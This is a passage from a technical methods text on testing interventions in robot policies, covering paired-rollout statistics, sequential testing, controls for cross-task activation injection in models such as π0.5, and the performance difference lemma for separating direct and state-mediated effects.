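Grant and colleagues report an example of this in their tests of how π0.5 and SmolVLA respond to missing instructions. They computed each success rate from 500 episodes, 50 for each of ten tasks, but the software always loaded the same start state for a given task. With r = 0.3, the 500 episodes provide about as much information as 32 independent ones.

Some of their conclusions hold despite this. On one suite, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% with the correct instruction to 5.8% with an empty one. To produce a fall that large, success must have dropped on at least nine of the ten tasks, which would be unlikely by chance even if each task counted as a single observation. On another suite, it fell from 91.0% to 55.0%, which could be explained by just four tasks going from success to complete failure. It is much less certain how far this second result extends to other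 layouts.

Jiang and colleagues face the same problem on SimplerEnv, where their baseline repeats 24 start states 12 times each, and they note that their intervals treat the 288 episodes as independent. Injection adds another source of dependence, since episodes that use the same donor recording share its peculiarities. In one test, Grant and colleagues ran 35 episodes, five for each of seven task pairs, and they also report the number of pairs in which all five episodes agreed.

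The best remedy is to use many layouts with one pair each. If the simulator offers only a few, the researcher can average the difference within each layout and treat the layouts as the observations. For benchmarks with several tasks, Jiang and colleagues give a paired test that keeps differences between tasks out of the noise estimate. Let δ be the intervened outcome minus the intact outcome in a pair, and let each task have S pairs. For task t, dₜ is the sum of δ and sₜ the sum of δ². The test statistic is

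Z = (sum of all δ) / √[ S/(S − 1) × sum over tasks of (sₜ − dₜ²/S) ].

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The pairs within each task still have to be independent, and the conclusion applies to the tasks tested.

### Testing many features

If a researcher tests 40 features that do nothing, each at the 5% level, two will appear to matter on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature has to pass at the 0.125% level. This raises the number of pairs needed per feature from 108 to about 228.

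One set of 228 intact rollouts can serve as the partner for all 40 features, which nearly halves the computation. The tests then depend on one another, but the correction remains valid. However, an unusually lucky set of intact rollouts makes intervening on every feature look harmful.

In a large scan, some ablations will appear to matter by chance. Grant and colleagues measured the effect of removing single features for 15,096 combinations of concept and task. If none of these ablations mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 755 false positives. The paper mostly reports effect sizes, such as the share of combinations in which success fell by at least 50 points. This avoids thousands of separate tests, but the largest measured effects in any scan are partly luck, so they overstate the true effects. New rollouts from new start states give a fair estimate of the selected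 features' effects.

### Stopping before the planned end

Checking the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stopping once they are significant at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed the problem in simulation by repeating a standard test as success and failure data accumulated. Adding rollouts when the planned number just misses significance also makes false alarms more likely.

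Anytime-valid methods allow any number of checks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops them for interventions on neural networks. The researcher first states the quantity to be estimated, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a declared set of inputs and interventions. For a robot, the declaration would include the start states and disturbances. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the average lies within

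√[ ln(2/δ) / 2n ]

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 rollouts and δ = 0.05, that is 9.6 percentage points.

To allow a check after every rollout, the method divides δ among all possible checks. The check after rollout n receives

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and these amounts add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Replacing δ with δₙ in the first formula widens the interval at 200 rollouts to 19.2 points. In exchange, the intervals at all checks are correct together with probability at least 95%, so the researcher can stop at any of them.

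Betting gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. A simplified version for paired rollouts starts with a capital of 1 and stakes half the current capital on each new pair. A lost pair multiplies the capital by 1.5, a gained pair multiplies it by 0.5, and a pair with equal outcomes leaves it unchanged. If the intervention has no effect, lost and gained pairs are equally likely, so the expected capital stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 to 1 in 40. A second bet in the other direction tests for improvements, and stopping when either capital reaches 40 keeps the total false-alarm rate below 5%.

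With 12 lost pairs and 2 gained, the capital is 1.5¹² × 0.5² = 32, and the test continues. One more lost pair raises it to 49, and the researcher can stop. If 12% of pairs are lost and 2% gained, somewhat more than half of such experiments would stop by pair 108, while the fixed test with 108 pairs detects the effect 80% of the time. The option to stop early therefore reduces power somewhat, though an experiment that hasn't stopped can continue.

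Asiaee adjusts each stake according to earlier results and repeats the bet against every possible value of the average. The interval consists of the values against which the capital has stayed below 1/δ. In a paired comparison of two simplified image classifiers, the estimated difference was −0.033. The interval based on dividing δ extended 0.067 to either side and included zero, while the betting interval extended only 0.016 and excluded it. Asiaee tested the method on an image classifier and on GPT-2 Small, not on robots. The mathematics also applies to robots if each pair is an independent draw from the declared conditions. The order must be random too, because a researcher who runs the easy starts first and stops early has tested only those.

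Asiaee's method also lets a researcher test likely failures more often without changing the quantity being estimated. Suppose a quarter of the declared pushes are sideways, but the researcher makes them 62.5% of the tests because they seem to cause most falls. Each sideways result then gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4, and each other result gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.375 = 2, which restores the declared proportions. In Asiaee's experiments, this sampling was better at finding failures than at confirming a high score. In one case, confirmation took 131 samples instead of 64.

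Snyder and colleagues designed their test, STEP, for the small samples typical of robotics. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials, and the method spreads the 5% risk of a false alarm evenly over them. Before the experiment starts, an optimisation determines which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial. For two versions of a towel-folding policy that succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, STEP needed only 19 trials per policy to reach a decision. But the 50 trials repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, which doesn't fit the method's assumption of independent draws. STEP also treats the two policies' outcomes as unrelated, so it doesn't benefit from pairing.

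### On a physical robot

Real trials take time, equipment, energy, and human effort for supervision and resets, and a failed attempt may also damage an object (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, in *Physical AI*). At three minutes per trial, 108 pairs take almost 11 hours. Detecting a small effect can require more trials than is practical. Snyder and colleagues ran 100 trials of placing a carrot on a plate in each of two conditions. The success rates were 59% and 68%, and none of the sequential tests detected a difference. If those were the true rates, a fixed-sample unpaired test would need about 445 trials per condition.

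The researcher can still pair trials by start state and policy noise, but not by friction or by how a soft object settles. Marks on the table or a transparent overlay of the first camera image help the operator put everything back in the same place. Running the intact policy twice from each arrangement measures the remaining variation, including reset errors.

Each pair should run the two conditions back to back, in random order. If the intact policy runs in the morning and the intervened one in the afternoon, then warmer motors, different light or a worn gripper pad can produce a difference unrelated to the intervention. Switching conditions takes little effort because a script can turn the edit on or off without changing the weights.

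The operator shouldn't know which condition comes next. Otherwise, small differences in where the object is placed or how soon someone presses the stop button can favour one condition. The script can choose the condition after the operator has finished the reset, and save it to a file that nobody opens until scoring is complete. Blinding may still fail if the intervention makes the arm shake, so the experimenters should write down the criteria for stopping a trial beforehand. A trial stopped for safety counts as a failure whichever condition it ran under, since leaving it out would remove the intervention's worst effects from the results.

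## Ruling out other explanations: a cross-task injection experiment

Paired rollouts can establish that an intervention changed a robot's behaviour, but not why. If a robot abandons its task after an injection, the injected activations may have given it a different goal or simply broken the policy. Distinguishing these explanations requires controls. Grant and colleagues included an unusually full set of controls in their cross-task injection experiments, which also show what such controls can miss.

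### The experiment and its main result

The donor performs task A, and the recipient faces scene B with the instruction for task B. Each time π0.5 computes an action, the researchers overwrite the outputs of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, numbered from 0).

The table shows how often the robot's actions resembled the donor's more than those of a normal task B rollout, leaving out ties:

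| Model | Episodes | Closer to the donor | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that these models have learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning stored movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace regardless of the visible scene.

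The rates for different models aren't directly comparable. GR00T's average combines 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal, 52.2% on LIBERO-Object and 33.3% on the suite of long tasks. In SmolVLA, the researchers could overwrite only what each layer's feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. The rest of the stream still carried information about scene B, so the lower rate may reflect a weaker intervention. In ACT, a policy without language input, the injection left every action unchanged. An edit that never reached the output would have the same result, and Grant and colleagues don't count ACT as evidence either way.

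### Could any disturbance have done this?

A control without injection rules out the possibility that task B's movements resemble task A's anyway, because none of its 54 π0.5 episodes was closer to the donor.

Another possible explanation is that overwriting activations ruins the policy whatever the new activations contain. Same-scene injection tests this by using activations from a donor that performed the same task as the recipient. π0.5's success rate dropped little except on long tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's dropped more, from 98.8% to 87.8% on LIBERO-Goal and from 99.2% to 77.8% on LIBERO-Object. Overwriting therefore does some damage, but far too little to explain a fall to 5% or less.

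The collapse in success at task B is weak evidence for stored movements, because any change of goal would cause it. When the researchers gave π0.5 the instruction for task A on LIBERO-Goal and injected nothing, success at task B fell from 91.5% to 0%.

A third possibility is that any large change to the activations at these layers makes the policy produce some well-practised movement. To test this, Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length as the donor's activations. Of the 50 episodes, 22% resembled the donor, 42% resembled the recipient and 36% were ambiguous, and the average cosine similarity with either task was close to zero. In a later run, the robot still completed task B in 30% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, which is surprising for a policy with random activations in its last layer. The successes may have come after the recording ended, when the policy runs unmodified.

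The random vectors also show that unusual activations alone can't explain the result. Grant and colleagues measured how far activations lie from their normal range, accounting for how they usually vary together. At layer 16, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for ordinary ones. The random vectors were at least as far out as the injected activations, but they did not produce the donor's movements.

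### Timing and strength

Random vectors lack the structure of real activations. A stricter control injects real donor activations in the wrong order, and Grant and colleagues included one when they tested timing. To correct for donor activations arriving at the wrong moment, they aligned the donor's steps with the recipient's by matching the paths of the hand. The table gives the share of π0.5 episodes closer to the donor, with 54 episodes per condition for each policy:

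| Order of the donor's steps | Original policy | Three newly fine-tuned policies |
|---|---|---|
| By step number | 100% | 98.1–100% |
| Aligned by hand path | 94.4% | 66.7–68.5% |
| Shuffled | 87.0% | 70.4–72.2% |
| No injection | 0.0% | 1.9–5.6% |

For the original policy, alignment left the order unchanged in five of nine task pairs, so the 94.4% rate with alignment is weak evidence. In the newly fine-tuned policies, alignment changed about 70% of the steps and lowered the rate about as much as shuffling did. If the network were combining the donor's activations with the recipient's current situation, alignment should have helped.

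The shuffled condition also shows a weakness in the measure. A robot that performs the movements of task A in random order isn't carrying out task A, yet 87% of these episodes counted as closer to the donor. In most unshuffled LIBERO-Goal episodes, the robot's path was also closer to the donor's when compared by dynamic time warping, which is better evidence that the robot followed the donor's route.

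Partial strengths test whether the effect appears only when the researchers replace the activations completely. Grant and colleagues blended donor and live activations in 35 episodes per strength:

| Donor's share at each layer | Closer to the donor | Success at task B | Average cosine with the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 0.71 |
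| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 0.55 |

The effect doesn't require complete replacement, and Grant and colleagues interpret it as a graded bias. But "half strength" understates the donor's share, because they blend at two successive layers. The live signal from the layers up to 16 is halved twice, so only a quarter of it remains. With a setting of 0.25, about 56% remains (0.75²). The switch from recipient to donor therefore happens somewhere between 44% and 75% donor, about where one would expect it from simply mixing two movements.

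Injecting into one pathway at a time tests where the effect comes from. In SmolVLA, injections into the action expert produced movement closer to the donor's about three times as often as injections into the vision-language part. As in the virtual rodent, the part nearer the output influences the movement more.

### Trials on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They then injected activations between two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. This time they matched the sampling noise to the donor's. The table shows how often observers judged that the arm performed the donor's task:

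| Condition | Stacking injected, toy requested | Toy injected, stacking requested |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The eight failures in the second column all followed a missed grasp of the toy.

These trials can't show whether the injection supplied a goal or a movement, because the donor's object was still where it had been during the recording. The researchers therefore moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position. It closed its gripper on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if the researchers had put one there. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

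### How close the injection comes to playback

The displaced-object test shows that the injected policy doesn't look for the donor's object. But the scene has almost no influence on the action during injection, so the test doesn't establish that the policy itself stores movements tied to coordinates.

Layer 17 is the last layer of π0.5's action expert, and only the output step comes after it. Overwriting it gives the output step the donor's activations whatever the cameras show. The edit to layer 16 then makes no difference, because its effect has to pass through layer 17. Grant and colleagues' own noise test confirms this, because the network exactly reproduced the donor's action when the noise matched. Saving the donor's actions and sending them to the motors with the network switched off would give the same result.

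Playback alone explains the displaced-object result. Recorded actions lead to the recorded position whether or not the policy that produced them was using its cameras. This policy was using them, since it reached the moved object when nothing was injected.

Playback would also explain why the amount of training made no difference. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and all 54 injected episodes were closer to the donor each time. They take this as evidence that a shortage of fine-tuning data doesn't cause the binding to coordinates. But injection this close to the output should work equally well in a policy that had learned to locate every object by sight.

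The falling cosine in the strength experiment also fits this explanation. With unmatched noise and full replacement, the action is the donor's action plus a noise difference. At half strength, the live part of the computation can still remove some of the noise, which may be why the cosine with the donor peaks there.

The simulated scenes also limit what we can conclude from the 99.6%. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, points out that all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout. LIBERO-Goal supplied 1,614 of π0.5's 1,968 episodes. Grant and colleagues describe the robot as moving to where the donor's objects would have been, but on LIBERO-Goal the objects are actually there. A policy that had adopted task A as its goal and was watching the scene would take much the same path.

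Even the word "coordinate" goes beyond the evidence. In the simulated tasks, π0.5 outputs changes in the hand's position, so replayed actions end at the recorded place only if the arm starts from the same pose. If it started 5 centimetres further left, the replayed path should end 5 centimetres further left.

In an earlier version of their study, Grant and colleagues mention open-loop replay as a possible explanation, and argue that the policy commits to a path tied to coordinates either way. Under replay, though, the recording fixes the path, so we don't know what the policy would have done. They also describe a control they haven't run, which would shift and rotate the whole simulated world, including the robot, to separate coordinates fixed in the workspace from coordinates relative to the scene. But with injection at the last layer, the network would output the same numbers in either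 world, and the result would depend only on how the arm's controller interprets them.

### Edits that leave the scene in play

Interventions earlier in the network are more informative, because later layers can still combine the edit with current images. Grant and colleagues made such edits in the vision-language part. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same token length, which left π0.5 without a goal on LIBERO-Goal. They then added a single direction to the activations at the instruction's positions in layer 2. The direction came from the difference between the true instruction and the filler:

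| Instruction | Edit | Successes in 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| True | None | 139 |
| Filler | None | 12 |
| Filler | Direction for the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler | Random direction of equal size | 6 |
| Filler | Direction for another task | 2 |

Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The cameras stayed live throughout, so the policy had to turn the edited goal into movements itself. However, the researchers computed each direction from rollouts in the same scene, so a memorised path could have been enough. They also didn't test whether the edit can overcome a competing instruction.

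*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* changed the layout between donor and recipient. In one comparison, the donor's banana is in the same place as the recipient's apple, and the recipient's banana is on the other side. Patching the noun's activations in an early layer can redirect the planned reach to the recipient's banana. Early-layer patches therefore transfer which object to pick, and the network computes the position from the recipient's images. Patches in later layers transfer the position instead.

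Both results suggest that the last layers represent a movement because earlier layers compute where to go. Any policy that locates objects by sight must represent a position or movement somewhere before its output. But the evidence from *Causal Analysis* comes only from the first step of each episode, and its π0.5 was not trained on LIBERO. A policy fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow range of layouts may rely more on memory.

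### What happens when objects move

Benchmarks that move objects test this without injection. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports 8,000 episodes of a LIBERO-trained π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. The success rate was 92.0% with paraphrased instructions and 80.2% with changed object appearance, but 22.2% with swapped positions and 25.1% with a different target. This supports Grant and colleagues' view that the policy depends heavily on familiar positions.

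A low success rate doesn't show what the policy did instead of the task. According to *ManipScope*, the target in LIBERO-Object occupies one of only two positions across all ten tasks, so a policy can learn to associate an object's name with a position. When the objects move, a failure to reach the new position looks the same as a failure to follow the instruction.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), researchers swapped objects and found that π0.5 often went for whatever now stood in the target's old place. When they moved the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it by sight. In nine rollouts they did both, and each time π0.5 tracked the displaced object near the target's old place rather than the one named in the instruction. The familiar position seems to determine which object the policy goes for, while vision guides the hand to it. This is a serious failure, but the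 policy isn't blindly executing a stored path. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes a similar split in SmolVLA. As object placement became more varied, the policy still reached and grasped coherently but increasingly chose the wrong object.

How well a policy performs after objects are moved can also depend on its training. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy trained on 50 demonstrations averaged 79.3% on three tasks after the objects had moved by 5 centimetres, while a policy trained on one demonstration averaged 10.4%. The comparison with Grant and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is loose because the amounts of data differ. Still, moving the objects revealed a large difference in what the policies had learned, whereas the injection result was the same for every amount of data.

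### The control that would decide

A more decisive experiment would apply the early goal edit in a changed layout and let the policy act in closed loop. Suppose the researchers compute the edit for "pick up the soup" with the soup at a left-hand spot and the butter at a right-hand spot. They then swap the two objects, move both 10 centimetres towards the robot, and apply the edit with a filler instruction. Each hypothesis predicts a different end point for the hand:

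| Where the hand goes | What the goal edit retrieves |
|---|---|
| The original left-hand spot, now empty | A fixed position or stored movement |
| The butter, near the left-hand spot | A familiar place, with vision guiding the approach |
| The soup, near the right-hand spot | The named object, wherever it is |

The researchers should run the intact policy in the same layout with the true instruction, since the edited policy can't be expected to do better. They could then repeat the injection at successively later layers. At some layer the hand should start going to the recorded position, which would show by what depth the network has selected a location. Only the early-layer results bear on whether the goal itself is tied to coordinates. The injection must also leave the image activations unchanged, because overwriting every token position amounts to showing the network the donor's images.

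The other baseline is a replay of the donor's saved actions, which studies of imitation learning already use. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), for example, reports that closed-loop control raises the success rate on LIBERO by 13 to 43 percentage points over open-loop replay. If an injection can't be distinguished from a replay even after objects have moved, it reveals little about how the policy would have used the scene.

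### A checklist of controls

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Write the live activations back unchanged | The intervention code itself alters behaviour |
| Check that a large edit changes the action | A null result comes from an edit that never reached the output |
| Run the recipient without injection | The two tasks look alike anyway |
| Inject from a donor doing the same task | Overwriting damages the policy whatever the content |
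| Give the donor's instruction without injection | Any change of goal would lower success at the recipient's task |
| Inject random vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| Shuffle the donor's steps | The measure rewards a general likeness to the donor |
| Align by phase or event | Badly timed activations cause the result |
| Match the sampling noise | Different noise adds to or hides the effect |
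| Vary the strength | The effect exists only at an extreme setting |
| Inject one layer or pathway at a time | Another part of the network is responsible |
| Replay the donor's actions without the network | The injection only plays back a recording |
| Move and swap the objects | The donor's path happens to suit the recipient's scene |
| Start the arm from another pose | Relative movements look like fixed coordinates |

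## Separating the direct change in action from the effect of changed states

If the controls show that a lesion makes a robot fall more often, this rollout effect combines the direct change in action with the effect of the new states that follow. Separating the two shows whether the policy needs the component to avoid unstable states or to recover from them.

### Both networks on both sets of states

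The cart with the weakened policy, whose response is half as strong, shows the problem on a small scale. The table gives both policies' commands at both carts' positions, ten steps after a push:

| | At the intact cart's position (0.11) | At the weakened cart's position (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact policy | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| Weakened policy | −0.11 | −0.35 |

If s is the intact cart's state and s′ the weakened cart's, the total change in action is

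f′(s′) − f(s) = [f′(s′) − f(s′)] + [f(s′) − f(s)],

which here is 0.35 − 0.49 = −0.14. The first bracket is the direct change in action and the second is the intact policy's response to the changed state. Measured at the intact cart's position instead, the direct change is only about 0.1, so a result has to state whose states it uses.

For a real policy, the researcher saves the observations, memory and noise from both rollouts, then runs the original and intervened networks on each set. This needs no further rollouts, so it also works with recordings from a physical robot. If the two networks' actions differ much more on the intervened policy's states than on the original policy's, the lesion mainly affects how the policy responds once the robot has left the states it usually visits.

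### The performance difference lemma

The difference in action alone isn't enough to calculate how much reward or time the robot loses later. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved an identity that gives this loss, now called the performance difference lemma. They used it to analyse how policies improve during training, but it holds for any two policies.

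Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode if the intact policy acts throughout. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total if the robot first takes action a and the intact policy then takes over. The advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

is what that one action gains or loses. If J is a policy's expected total reward, the lemma is

J(f′) − J(f) = expected sum of A(s′ₜ, a′ₜ) over the steps of a rollout of f′,

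where s′ₜ and a′ₜ are the states the intervened policy visits and the actions it takes there. The state has to include everything that affects the future: the body, the objects, the steps remaining, the policy's memory and any unexecuted part of an action chunk.

The derivation is short. An action earns a reward rₜ and leads to the next state, so on average the advantage at step t equals

rₜ + V(s′ₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ).

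When we add these terms over a rollout, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the value after the last step is zero. This leaves the total reward of the intervened rollout minus V(s₀), and the average of this difference is J(f′) − J(f).

Kakade and Langford's version of the performance difference lemma discounts later rewards. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a version for episodes of fixed length, and *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) proves one for a fixed sequence of disturbances, as in paired rollouts.

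The one-step estimate keeps the intervened actions but evaluates them at the intact policy's states:

expected sum of A(sₜ, f′(sₜ)) over the steps of a rollout of f.

*Muesli* (2021), which describes a method for training policies, gives a formula for the part of the effect that this estimate omits, the part due to changed states. The formula multiplies the difference in how often the two policies visit each state by the average advantage of the intervened action there, then sums over all states. A state contributes only if the policies visit it at different rates and the intervened action there is better or worse than the intact policy's.

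### A slip that only the intact policy can correct

Suppose a robot has to follow a line for 100 steps and receives a penalty of 1 for every step that ends off the line. The intact policy never slips off the line and would return at once if something pushed the robot off. The intervened policy slips with probability 0.01 at each step and can't return.

In the states the intact policy visits, the robot is always on the line. One intervened action there incurs an average penalty of 0.01, because the intact policy corrects any slip at the next step. Summing over 100 steps gives an estimate of 1.

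The true cost is much higher. The probability that the intervened policy is off the line after t steps is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up for t = 1 to 100 gives 37.2. The lemma divides the cost as follows:

| Robot at the start of the step | Expected number of steps | Extra cost of the intervened action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 63.4 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Off the line | 36.6 | 1 | 36.6 |

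Nearly all the damage comes from states that the intact rollouts don't contain.

In a version of the example where neither policy can return to the line after a slip, full rollouts still have a cost of 37.2. The one-step estimate rises to 50.5, because a slip with n steps left now adds n to the cost even if the intact policy takes over. This estimate is too high because it counts a new slip at every step, although a robot that has already left the line can't leave it again. Changed states therefore add 36.2 to the cost in the original version and subtract 13.3 in this one. The policy also relies on the component mostly for recovery in the original version, but only for avoiding slips in this one.

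The split is partly a matter of convention. Because the lemma holds for any two policies, we can swap their roles and let the intervened policy take over after each action. With this swap, each slip in the original version loses all the remaining steps, and the whole 37.2 is attributed to states that the intact policy visits. Researchers should therefore report which policy takes over.

The one-step estimate is accurate if the intervention acts rarely enough. Kakade and Langford consider a policy that uses the new action with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. For small α, the change in reward is α times the one-step estimate, plus an error of order α². The same design works as an experiment, with a script that switches the edit on at random. For the line-following robot with the intact policy able to recover, it would give:

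| Share of steps with the edit | Cost predicted from the one-step estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 37.2 |

A cost that rises much faster than the share of edited steps suggests that the intact policy had been repairing the damage in between.

There are bounds on the gap, but they don't help with most ablations. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove that the true reward falls below the one-step estimate by at most

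4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute advantage, γ is the discount factor, and α is now the largest distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both policies are deterministic, any difference in action, however small, makes α equal to 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then 39,600ε. In the line-following task, ε is at least 1, so the bound is at least 39,600, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100.

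### Pulses and branches

A pulse followed by release shows whether the intact policy can recover from the intervention. The researcher applies the edit for a limited time, then switches it off and lets the rollout continue. In both versions of the line-following task, the cost of 50 edited steps averages 10.9. During the 50 steps after release, the cost is 0 if the intact policy can return to the line and 19.7 if it can't.

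Switching off an edit doesn't restore the network's memory, so the after-effects may come from inside the network. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes an untrained spiking network of 172,433 neurons, built from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. When the network was silent, a weak input to its smell receptors set off activity that continued after the input ended, with 67% of the Kenyon cells (neurons that encode odours) still firing. When the researchers scaled down the output of one class of neuron, activity rose with the input and fell back when it stopped. In the unscaled network, the effect of a pulse would therefore look permanent even if the body had returned to its old position.

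Branching can separate after-effects carried by the physical state from those carried by the policy's memory. When the intervention ends, the researcher saves the simulator state and starts two branches, one with the intervened run's body state and the intact run's memory, and the other with the reverse. Continued trouble in the first branch suggests that the physical state is responsible, while continued trouble in the second suggests that memory is. These combinations may not occur in normal use, so the mismatch between body and memory can itself cause trouble.

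Branching also gives the terms of the lemma directly. Schulman and colleagues train policies with a version of branching called the vine method. They restore a simulator to states along recorded rollouts, try several actions from each state, and follow each action with a short rollout. All branches from one state share random numbers, as paired rollouts do.

Two branches from each saved state are enough. In one, the intervention changes a single action before the intact policy resumes control, and in the other, the intact policy acts throughout. The average difference between the two branches is the advantage. Summing these differences over the states the intervened policy visits gives the full effect, while summing them over the intact policy's states gives the one-step estimate. The researcher doesn't have to branch at every step, because sampling five random steps from each 100-step rollout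 and multiplying the sum of their differences by 20 gives an unbiased estimate of the total.

### Playback of commands

Replaying a robot's recorded commands while ignoring its sensors shows what the commands achieve without feedback. Minnick and colleagues ran this test with their network in a simulated fly body. Every 50 milliseconds, odours and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and motor neurons set six amplitudes, one for each leg. The fly had to reach odour sources in nine arenas, most of which had walls in the way.

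Each of 20 simulated flies ran three times in every arena. The researchers recorded the leg amplitudes in a normal run, then turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and ran it both in closed loop and with the recorded amplitudes:

| Control | Start | Sources reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Normal | 3.36 |
| Closed loop | Turned by 30° | 3.29 |
| Recorded leg commands | Turned by 30° | 0.07 |

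The turn itself made no significant difference (p = 0.13), but without sensory feedback 169 of 180 runs reached nothing.

The turned start makes the test informative, because in a deterministic simulator a replay from the original start would repeat the recorded run and reach just as many sources. But a turn of 30 degrees also makes failure almost certain. If a source is 25 millimetres away, a straight path turned by 30 degrees ends about 13 millimetres from it, and the fly has to come within 2.5 millimetres. The result therefore establishes that the task needs feedback, but replays with smaller turns would be needed to find how large an error the recorded commands could tolerate.

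Some feedback also remained during the replays, because the controller that turns amplitudes into steps has its own reflexes for stumbling. A hand-written rule steers the fly using the difference in odour between its left and right sides, and the network only determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. Minnick and colleagues therefore claim that navigation in this body depends on the sensory loop, regardless of what produces the commands.

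A researcher can compare each policy with a replay of its own commands from a shifted start. If the intact policy does much better than its replay but the intervened policy does no better than its own, the intervention has removed the benefit of feedback.

A researcher can also replay only the changes in action by recording f′(s) − f(s) along an intact rollout, then adding these differences to the intact policy's actions in a new rollout from the same start. This applies the direct change as a fixed disturbance and lets the intact policy respond to it. Ten steps after the push, the cart's position is 0.11 with the intact policy, 0.24 with the added differences and 0.35 with the weakened policy. The fixed disturbance therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the extra distance. The rest arises because the weakened policy also responds too weakly to the additional error.

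### Playback of sensations

The opposite test replays what the senses received. Buckley, Tajima and colleagues (2016), in *Brain State Control by Closed-Loop Environmental Feedback*, use it to separate the effect of sensory input from the effect of controlling that input. In their simplest model, brain activity B decays with time constant τ, receives random noise ξ and affects its own sensory input with strength w:

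dB/dt = −B/τ + wB + ξ.

In the replay condition, B receives the input recorded in an earlier closed-loop run, with new internal noise. If w = −1/τ and the variance of B without sensory input is scaled to 1, the variance is 0.5 in closed loop and 1.17 in replay. The input is the same in both, but in replay it opposes the earlier run's fluctuations instead of the current ones, so it increases the variance.

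Buckley and colleagues tested the prediction on recordings from paralysed zebrafish larvae. When a fish tried to swim, signals from its motor nerves moved a striped pattern backwards, as if the fish were moving forward. The same fish later saw a replay of the pattern, which no longer responded to its attempts. Slow fluctuations in neural activity were weaker in closed loop than during the replay (p = 0.046), and neurons were less correlated with one another (p = 0.005). The first result is only just significant, but a second analysis supports it. Using only the replay data, the researchers estimated how much feedback should suppress each neuron, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with the observed suppression.

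The experiment also shows why closed-loop recordings are hard to interpret. When Buckley and colleagues used the closed-loop data to estimate how swimming affected neural activity, part of the response appeared to come before its cause, because neural activity also drives swimming. In the estimate from the replay data, the response followed its cause.

An artificial policy allows a cleaner version. Given the same observations, starting memory and noise, an intact policy should reproduce its activations, apart from rounding error. Any other difference means that the researcher failed to save something. The researcher can then feed the same observations to the intervened policy and let it update its own memory. This shows how the intervention's effects build up inside the network without feedback from the body. If the policy receives its previous action as input, the researcher has to choose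 between replaying the recorded action and supplying the new one, which restores part of the feedback loop.

### Treatments that vary over time

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a treatment changes a patient's condition and the condition then influences the next treatment. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, describe the methods Robins developed for this problem from the 1980s onwards. In their example, patients with HIV may receive drugs at two times, and doctors measure an immune-cell count in between. The first treatment affects the count, which then influences the second treatment. Standard regression can give misleading results whether or not it adjusts for such a variable.

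Robins's g-formula gives the probability of an outcome y if everyone receives treatments a₁ and a₂:

P(y under a₁, a₂) = sum over l of P(y given a₁, l, a₂) × P(l given a₁).

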